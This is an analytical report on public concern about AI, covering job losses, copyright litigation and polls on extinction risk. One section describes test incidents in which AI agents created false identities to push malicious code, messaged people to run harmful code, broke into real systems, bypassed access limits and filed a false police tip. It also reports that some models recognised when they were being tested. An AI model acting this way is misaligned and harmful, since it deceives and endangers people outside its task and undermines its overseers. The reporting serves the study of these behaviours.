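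A fall of 5.3% over almost three years is a real loss to the people affected, especially where call centres offer one of the few ways into office work, but it is much smaller than the collapse many people expected. Predictions of mass unemployment may still come true, since the technology is improving quickly and companies take years to reorganise around a new tool. The estimate of about 60% of jobs in rich countries counts jobs with tasks that AI could take over or help with, not jobs already lost. In the ADP sample, even the most exposed occupations employed more people in 2026 than in 2022.

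### What misaligned systems did in 2026

Misaligned AI has now caused incidents too. In one of several that year, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to try to get the answers to a hacking test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had its own case in July. It had asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models. In ten of them, an agent went beyond this task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

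In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent real people messages meant to get them, or their AI assistants, to run harmful code. AISI shut everything down within about an hour of discovering the problem, and its investigators found no resulting real-world harm. The only known effects were that the agents took up people's time and that GitHub, which hosts the project, had to do some cleaning up. AISI added that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

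Anthropic's models got further in four other incidents, also during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the first three, in which models broke into three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. These were real intrusions, so misaligned AI has already done some harm, but Anthropic has not described lasting damage to the victims.

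Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also gives some idea of how rare such events were. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and missed one of the four incidents. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Most of those records had nothing to do with hacking, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. The result is reassuring about how often such incidents occur if Claude can be trusted to recognise the problem in models from its own family.

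Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of milder cases from the company's tests and its own everyday use of Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

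One of these cases involved the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form to say that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the message as spam, and no detective received it. The police learned of it from Anthropic more than eleven weeks later. They replied that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that companies must stop their systems from giving investigators false information.

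The message did almost no practical harm. But nobody had asked the model to deceive the police, and a more plausible message might have wasted days of someone's time.

### How often do agents do this?

Ten runs out of 122 are a poor guide to how AI agents behave in general, because all ten came from one exercise. AISI's researchers therefore built 100 simulated exercises in which an agent had a permitted target and could also attack an outsider. Nothing the agents did could reach the real internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and how often a model wrote in its reasoning that its tool responses were fake.

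| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tools' responses were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

These figures don't measure how often the models would attack a stranger in ordinary use. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block hacking, chose hard problems and started each agent with a record of failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra's attacks did break its instructions, but its 32% is especially hard to interpret because a model that treats everything around it as fake might behave differently when it thinks its surroundings are real.

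Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that somebody was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

### Early signs or ordinary failures?

The argument that these incidents were ordinary failures starts with how people set up the tests. AISI had left the internet connected, turned the safety filters off and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so there seemed to be no legitimate way to finish. In Anthropic's four incidents, the company had given the models false information about where they were. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* stresses that the cause was not a model deciding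 to break out. IT Brief UK quoted Waseem Ahmed, an engineer, as saying that "AI went rogue" misses what happened in the AISI case, which he attributed to an agent seeking its goal.

On this view, a badly supervised program did damage, or nearly did, and better supervision should prevent a repeat. Engineers should apply familiar remedies by restricting network access, watching agents while they work and checking that a task has a solution. AISI is doing all three. None of its agents tried to break out of the secure environment into the institute's other systems, and none stopped the staff from ending the runs.

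Some of AISI's agents attacked outsiders even though they had everything they needed to finish the exercise properly. To investigate why, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the worst run from a summary of the agent's earlier work, with simulated responses in place of the internet. They revised the summary to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

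Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when the researchers questioned them separately, they said an attack would harm real people. This is a good reason to discount the refusal Thorstad got from GPT-4o in conversation.

People who see early signs of catastrophe worry more about the mechanism than the damage. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. It created false identities because they helped it finish the task, much as Carlsmith predicts that capable planners will acquire whatever helps them. AISI said that such deception had been largely theoretical until recently. Uuk and colleagues had not trusted any of the laboratory studies to hold outside the experiment, but this accident happened on the real internet, to people who had not agreed to take part.

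But the evidence covers only part of the route to catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for loss of control: access, the ability to undermine human control, and a tendency to act against people's wishes. The incidents bear most directly on the last. Testers gave the agents their access and have since tightened it. The agents' ability to undermine human control was limited enough that one careful maintainer defeated the most serious attempt. They were only trying to complete an exercise, and did not try to keep themselves running or to gain lasting power over anybody. Carlsmith's fourth step involves more than a trillion dollars of damage, and these incidents caused far less.

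The small amount of harm so far doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely. Nobody could be discussing extinction if it had already happened, so the record of past harm would look much the same at this stage whether the danger was serious or imaginary. For the same reason, nobody can use that record to check a forecast such as Hubinger's 10%. Investigators can learn from a near miss in aviation because they know how the planes could have collided, but no one has comparable knowledge of how a rejected piece of code might lead to a permanent loss of human control.

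Future tests could favour one view over the other. If these are ordinary failures, developers should be able to train them away, and the improvement should hold when a model can't tell that it is being tested. If they are early signs, more capable models should do worse unless someone fixes the underlying cause. The results so far are mixed. Attack rates rose from Claude Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell sharply in Anthropic's later models. They also rose from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. When Mythos 5 didn't attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5's reasoning more often cited the reason one would hope for, that the attack was outside its task or would do harm.

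## What is the copyright dispute, and who puts it first?

Economists struggle to say how many jobs AI has eliminated, but the facts about copyright are clearer. AI developers copied enormous numbers of books, articles, pictures and songs, and the main dispute is whether they needed permission.

### How a book becomes training data

Suppose Nadia publishes a thriller and a developer wants to train a language model on it. The developer first needs a copy. It might buy the book and scan it, pay the publisher for the file, or download it from a website that pirates books. Developers mostly collect newspaper articles with software that saves web pages automatically.

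The developer then cuts the text into short pieces, usually words or parts of words, and gives each distinct piece a number. In training, the model receives a stretch of Nadia's text and predicts the next piece. A program compares the prediction with what Nadia wrote and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right piece slightly more likely. The program repeats this many times with text from a vast number of other writers.

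The finished model consists of those parameters and contains no file with the thriller in it. But if a passage appeared many times in the training data, the adjustments can add up until the model reproduces it almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Many chatbots also use other people's work through retrieval, which involves no training. When someone asks about today's news, the chatbot fetches a web page and bases its answer on it.

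There may be one copy of a copyrighted work on the developer's computers, another in the model and a third in one of the model's answers. A court can find one of these copies lawful and another unlawful.

Nadia may object that nobody asked her permission, that nobody paid her, or that readers can now get a passable thriller from a chatbot. A licence would deal with the first two complaints but not the third, because a model trained with her permission would compete with her books just as much. A fee also wouldn't satisfy a writer who would have refused at any price.

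According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, OpenAI and Microsoft reply that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them. OpenAI also says that memorised text hardly ever reaches users. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company told a court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000.

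That figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, and most chats presumably have nothing to do with the news, so the rate would be low in any case. It also doesn't measure the competition Nadia complains about, since a chatbot could take her readers without repeating any of her sentences.

### When does American law allow the copying?

The developers' main defence in the United States is fair use. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) describes it as a principle that permits unauthorised use of copyrighted works in certain circumstances. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. For the first, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose rather than just replacing the original.

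The first American appeals court to apply this test to AI training ruled against the developer on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), the judge who wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. It trained the search engine on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each with a question and some good and bad answers. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters's research service, Westlaw. The case concerned 2,243 of those headnotes.

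*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning on each fair use factor. ROSS argued that its purpose was new because its customers never saw a headnote. The judges replied that Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". The nature of the work slightly favoured ROSS, since the headnotes were published and largely factual. ROSS had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court said this was more than it needed, because it could have written questions from about ten million free court opinions, and "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying". The effect on the market counted heavily against ROSS, which had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and won over some of Westlaw's customers.

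The court noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, since it only returned existing passages. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. That reasoning could help either side. Nadia's lawyer would argue that a model trained on thrillers can write thrillers, which is close to the original purpose. The developer's lawyer would reply that the same model also translates letters and corrects computer code, and that nobody could build it without a huge range of modern writing.

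In June 2025, two judges in the same Californian district ruled within two days of each other on whether training generative AI on books is fair use. Both decisions depended largely on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, according to a comparison by Ohio State University Libraries. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a general library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found for the developer, though much more reluctantly. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises Chhabria as saying that such training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because the authors' lawyers had argued the case badly.

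Alsup and Chhabria disagreed mainly about competition. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a machine could flood the market with books, which could harm authors even if none of its output copied anyone's work. Lawyers call this harm market dilution. Chhabria found that the authors suing Meta had not given him enough evidence of it. As of July 2026, nobody had appealed his fair-use decision, and a trial was due on other issues.

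Neither decision binds other courts, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that each judge ruled only on the facts before him. The US Copyright Office had similarly said that May that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

### What did Anthropic pay for?

Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91% of them. The settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), and the judge rejected objections that it was too small.

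Anthropic settled because it had taken millions of books from pirate websites. Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was legal. On his reasoning, a company that bought one copy of Nadia's thriller, scanned it and trained a model on it would owe her nothing beyond the price of the book. The settlement gave many authors money, but it did not establish that developers need their consent, and it did not address competition. Because it was a settlement, it also set no precedent for other courts.

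### The newspapers and authors against OpenAI

The most important undecided American case is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 the courts combined a dozen similar cases and sent them to Stein.

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. They exchanged final written arguments by 24 November, and Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) says that the court will next schedule a hearing. He can consider the ROSS ruling but doesn't have to follow it, because a different appeals court oversees New York.

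*News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that the publishers call both training and retrieval unfair and deny having given any implied permission. According to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Stein agrees, the developers could keep their trained models but still have to pay newspapers for the news used in answers.

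A lot of money depends on the decision. The publishers say the case covers 10.8 million works, so even $100 for each would come to more than a billion dollars. OpenAI accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday", and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* credits fair use with benefits such as faster medical research. Those benefits may be real, but they don't show that OpenAI should get the articles free, since hospitals also benefit the public and still pay for their electricity.

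Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government sided with OpenAI, telling Judge Stein that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability.

### Europe and the British argument over opting out

European courts have also had to decide whether a model contains copies of what it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI, holding that song lyrics memorised by a model count as copies inside it. A week earlier the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had too little evidence that the training happened in Britain. Higher courts can overturn both rulings.

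In Britain the political fight has been over a proposal, which the government had favoured, to let developers train on any copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Nadia would have to find out how to opt out, and do so in time, or lose the right to refuse. Musicians and authors campaigned hard against the proposal. The House of Lords also voted several times in 2025 to make developers disclose which works they had used, but the government passed its data bill without that requirement.

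Creators stopped the opt-out they feared when ministers announced on 18 March 2026 that it was no longer their preferred option. But ministers didn't replace it with the change in the law that creators wanted, or with anything else. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister for creative industries on 13 October. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she complained that the government had yet to say what regulation it intended. She also asked which minister was now in charge of the subject, and when a consultation on digital replicas, the AI imitations of performers' faces and voices, would start. It had been due that summer.

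### Who puts copyright first?

The people most active in the copyright dispute are mainly those who earn a living from copyright. Stein allowed outside groups to file 56 briefs in the OpenAI case. Hendrix lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guilds, record companies, music publishers and newspaper associations among those supporting the plaintiffs. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, counted 52 briefs a few days earlier and said that most backed the copyright owners.

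These professions are not unanimous. The Authors Alliance, a writers' group, filed on OpenAI's side, as did the writer Kevin Kelly and the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. Library associations and the American Council of the Blind also filed on its side. In a brief joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, the talent agency Creative Artists Agency officially took no side but argued that licences for AI training are workable. If they are, that weakens any claim that developers had no practical alternative to copying without permission.

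The number of briefs measures how many groups had a lawyer and a reason to write. It can't show how many people care, since a union with many thousands of members and a single law professor each file one brief.

A British petition comes slightly closer to measuring wider support. *Protect creators' rights*, by Phelan, asked the government to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. After the government's reply of 27 August 2026, the petition's page showed 10,463 signatures, about one for every 5,000 adults in the country. It needed 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate. The low count doesn't show that the public is indifferent, because most people never hear of most petitions, and those who do may agree without signing.

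Dinenage described the creators who had contacted her committee in *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview published by ALCS, a society that collects money for authors. She called the depth and breadth of their concerns striking and said they went well beyond stars such as Elton John and Paul McCartney. Her account is good evidence that ordinary writers and musicians are worried, but it isn't evidence about people outside creative work.

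This evidence fits the idea that copyright is more a profession's concern than the public's, but it can't confirm it. That would require putting the same carefully worded question to creators and everyone else. If a large majority answered yes to "Should AI companies ask permission before using an artist's work?", that would show that people support asking permission, not that the issue is a priority for them. If pollsters ask people to choose the worst risk from a list that omits copyright, the results can't show how many would have chosen it. And if a writers' union surveys its own members, most of the replies will probably come from those who are angry.

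### Why copyright can be prominent without being a common worry

An author covered by the Anthropic settlement could get about $3,000 a book by filing a claim. The same $1.5 billion divided among all American adults would come to less than $6 each. People with thousands of dollars at stake are more likely to join campaigns and hire lawyers than people with $6 at stake, even if both think the authors are right. Creators already had unions, trade associations and collecting societies, so they didn't have to organize from scratch. Newspapers also report the complaints of famous singers. Newspaper publishers are among those suing, which gives newspapers an interest in the story, though that doesn't prove they cover it more than it deserves.

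The law also helps keep copyright in the news. Nadia can point to her book, prove that a company copied it and sue. A graduate who never got an offer from an insurance firm can't show that AI was the reason, and usually has nobody to sue even if it was. The dozens of American copyright suits therefore give journalists a steady supply of hearings, rulings and settlements to report, while the slow disappearance of entry-level jobs gives them almost none. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, includes cases brought by Disney and by Getty Images. The amount of news about copyright is thus a poor guide to how many people put it first.

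For many creators, copyright and job loss are parts of the same worry. For example, a publisher that used to commission ten book covers a year from an illustrator might now generate eight of them with AI, and she might believe the image generator was trained on her portfolio. If she says AI is "stealing my work", she could mean the pictures, the commissions or both. A poll that made her choose between copyright and jobs would split one grievance into two.

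The remedies are different, however. If Marta won $3,000, she would still be eight commissions short every year. If the developer retrained its model entirely on licensed or out-of-copyright pictures, she would lose her legal claim and probably not get the commissions back. Her brother, a retired photographer, could have an equally good claim with no job to lose, while a call-centre worker could lose a job to a chatbot with no copyright at stake.

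The law comes closest to treating job loss and copying as one harm through the idea of market dilution. If judges accept Chhabria's reasoning, Marta could use her lost commissions to argue that the copying was not fair use. That argument is open to her only because somebody copied her pictures, so it would not help the call-centre worker.

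## How many people fear each harm, and which do they rank higher?

Polls are a better guide to what most people worry about than lawsuits and headlines, but pollsters usually ask about job loss and catastrophe in separate, differently worded questions. They may ask what people expect to happen in one and how worried they feel in the other, so the percentages mean little without the wording.

### Most Americans expect AI to cut jobs

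Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

The lower figure is for the longer period, which is odd because people who expect jobs to disappear within ten years presumably don't expect them all to come back in the next ten. The difference may be partly due to the 14% of Pew's respondents who said they weren't sure. Among those who made a forecast, 83% expected fewer jobs.

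Both questions measure what people expect to happen to the whole country, and people can expect a harm without fearing it. A retired teacher, for example, can expect AI to cut jobs without worrying about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked people about both the country and themselves. In its summer survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over ten years. In an earlier survey, in February and March, 29% were worried that they could lose their own job or some of their hours to AI. Another 30% weren't working, so about 41% of those with jobs were worried.

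Adults aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about their own jobs, at 44%, compared with 29% of those under 30. Yet the payroll records show the clearest losses among the youngest workers. The question may not capture their difficulty getting hired, because it asks about losing a job. On Gallup's broader question, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year.

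So the share of Americans who "fear AI job losses" could be 79%, 58% or 29%, depending on which question a journalist picks.

### Fear of catastrophe runs from 73% to 9%

The range is even wider for catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

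In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain of it (Landymore, 2026). Landymore's headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates this result, because the poll asked how likely people thought the danger was, not whether they were afraid. The Express Tribune's headline for the same poll, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is more accurate.

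Other pollsters asked whether the disaster was likely. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* cites an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026 and reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten.

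| Poll | Date | What the person had to believe or feel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, reported by Landymore | September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
| Yahoo/YouGov, quoted by Android Central | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
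| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will cause human extinction | 27% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose Grace thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity in her grandchildren's lifetime. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, and she might tell Politico that the chance is "moderate". But she would tell The Argument that extinction is not likely, and tell Rethink Priorities that it is not likely in the next ten years. Two of these polls would count her as worried about extinction and two would not, even though her view is the same in all four.

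Grace can't explain why the Yahoo/YouGov figure is almost twice The Argument's, when both surveys asked what was likely. One sampled all adults and the other registered voters. The Yahoo/YouGov respondents also seem to have called things likely quite readily: 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans couldn't control it. Those add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. Some may have been unsure and chosen "somewhat likely" for each. But people who call nearly every statement likely raise the figure for all of them, including the one about AI destroying humanity.

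AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) also shows how unstable these answers are. Among about 28 surveys from that year, one found a median estimate of a 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and another found 15%. A gap that large suggests that many people had no settled estimate to report. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, concluded that people's true estimates must be much lower than 15%, because they see several other risks as bigger. That doesn't quite follow, since someone could consistently give AI 15% and nuclear war 20%.

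A condition in the question can also raise the numbers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause in AI development, found that half of Americans considered serious damage to humanity very likely if companies built advanced AI "without proper safeguards". Someone confident that engineers will build those safeguards could agree, so it would be misleading to report that half the public expects serious damage.

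None of these questions isolates catastrophic misalignment. Someone who fears only that terrorists will use obedient AI can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that AI threatens human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause, with most Americans in that September poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But respondents could have taken "harm people" to mean anything from a robot injuring a worker to a permanent loss of control.

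### Did people become more afraid, or did the questions change?

Quinnipiac and Politico both polled in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's warning. People who had just seen that news may have answered differently from people polled a year earlier. Pollsters have to repeat the same question to tell whether a difference between polls comes from a change in opinion or in wording.

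YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. Concern then rose again, with YouGov (2025) recording an increase since March of that year.

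YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the later rise occurred among liberals but not conservatives. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. So the warnings of 2026 don't seem to have alarmed everyone equally, though liberals and conservatives may have heard the same news from very different sources.

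Other polls from that month show a similar political gap, but its size depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

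Fear of job loss and fear of human extinction from AI sometimes rise together and sometimes don't. In 2025, YouGov found that concern about extinction had risen since March, while the share of people who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry had fallen. In 2026, Gallup and Pew found more people expecting job losses, as more liberals came to fear extinction. Neither pattern shows that one fear affects the other, because changes in AI itself could be driving both. This applies even to the 2025 results, which a believer in the distraction hypothesis might read as one fear pushing out the other.

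### Asking for both on the same scale

Gallup's 79% and Quinnipiac's 73% aren't directly comparable, because Gallup asked what people expect and Quinnipiac asked what worries them. A few pollsters have asked about both harms in the same form, and they didn't all find the same harm ranked higher.

The most useful recent survey comes from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press runs with NORC. It asked Americans how important various aims should be in the government's handling of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported in October that eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting American workers, and the same share thought it should prioritise keeping AI under human control. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), "prioritise" means rating an aim extremely or very important.

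Respondents could have rated every aim very important, but only about half gave that rating to technological innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. This makes the near tie at the top more informative, because respondents were evidently willing to rate some aims lower.

But someone who wants AI kept "under human control" might be thinking of having a human approve every loan application or missile strike, rather than of preventing extinction. People can also think the government should do as much about control as about jobs, yet fear job loss more themselves. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, for its report on the poll. He said his biggest concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, the film about killer robots, and said he didn't know where AI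 would end up.

The largest poll that covers both harms comes from Anthropic (2026), a company with an interest in the answers. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the company in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, at 64%, and led in every state, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves, at 56%, and misinformation, at 52%.

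Anthropic says that people mentioned AI "going rogue" less often than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. It also says that only three of the 20 harms worried a majority, and that each worried at least a quarter. Together these statements imply that between 25% and 50% worried about rogue AI, so job loss led by at least 14 percentage points. The company counted anyone who chose "somewhat worried" or above. This low threshold applied to all 20 harms, so it affects the percentages more than the order.

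Anthropic warns about both job loss and loss of control, sells products that may contribute to both, and used its article on the survey to promote its own proposals for laws on AI safety and the economy. A finding that people are worried and want the government to act supports those proposals. That interest seems less likely to have pushed job loss above rogue AI, since Anthropic is better known for warning about rogue AI. The survey is the best evidence that Americans put job loss first, but its date may matter more than Anthropic's interest. YouGov finished its interviews in December 2025, before a year of unusually alarming news that included AI agents attacking real organisations and the resignations of September 2026.

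The order can reverse, with more people fearing human extinction than job loss, when the question is about a person's own job. In the late-2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs, 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race, while 72% were not concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI, which leaves at most 28% who were.

In a 2026 YouGov survey about the effects of technology in general, 41% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy. The extinction question covered nuclear weapons and every other technology as well as AI, so it should have drawn more concern than a question about AI alone.

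### Australians put catastrophe first

Most of this polling is American. The best exception is a survey of 1,141 Australians from January and February 2024. According to the University of Queensland's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (2024), people ranked preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" as the top priority for government action.

Respondents could choose only three priorities from a list that also included reducing job losses, so they had to choose between options. At least a quarter chose reducing job losses, but more chose the catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic's list of worries has the two in the opposite order.

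The most popular option was very broad, though. "Dangerous" outcomes could include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a hospital system recommending the wrong drug. A separate option for preventing human extinction ranked lower, though at least a quarter of people chose it. Like AP-NORC's, the survey asked what the government should do. Some people may worry more about their jobs but still think the government has more responsibility to prevent a disaster than to protect a particular job. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the country until someone asks Australians and Americans the same question.

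### A forced choice that leaves out jobs

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

This comparison is between misuse and misalignment, and job loss was not an option. It also doesn't show that the 52% who picked human misuse think extinction is unlikely. They may fear a dictator with an army of obedient killer robots. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least a quarter of all adults were both concerned about survival and more worried about misuse than misalignment.

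Some rules would also address both fears. Restricting what an AI agent can do on the internet, for example, would make it harder for a criminal to use the agent and for the agent to go beyond its task.

### Why a 2023 poll seemed to put catastrophe first

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans from June 2018, well before ChatGPT. It covered 13 problems that AI might cause, including job loss and misalignment. Each person saw five of the problems, chosen at random, estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage it.

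Americans rated privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation as the most likely problems. Technological unemployment and "value alignment" were both in a middle group, which people rated about seven percentage points less likely on average. Americans therefore gave job loss and misalignment similar ratings five years before the *Statement on AI Risk*. Copyright wasn't among the 13 problems they rated.

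The survey described value alignment mildly, as the risk that an AI system would unintentionally make decisions that go against its users' values, "such as physically harming people". Another item described catastrophic failures of AI in the military or in critical infrastructure that could kill at least 10% of all humans. People rated this less likely and less important to manage than value alignment, although it would be far worse. Zhang and Dafoe inferred that people took likelihood into account when they judged importance. If so, people can give a harm a low importance rating because they think it is unlikely, even if they think it would matter.

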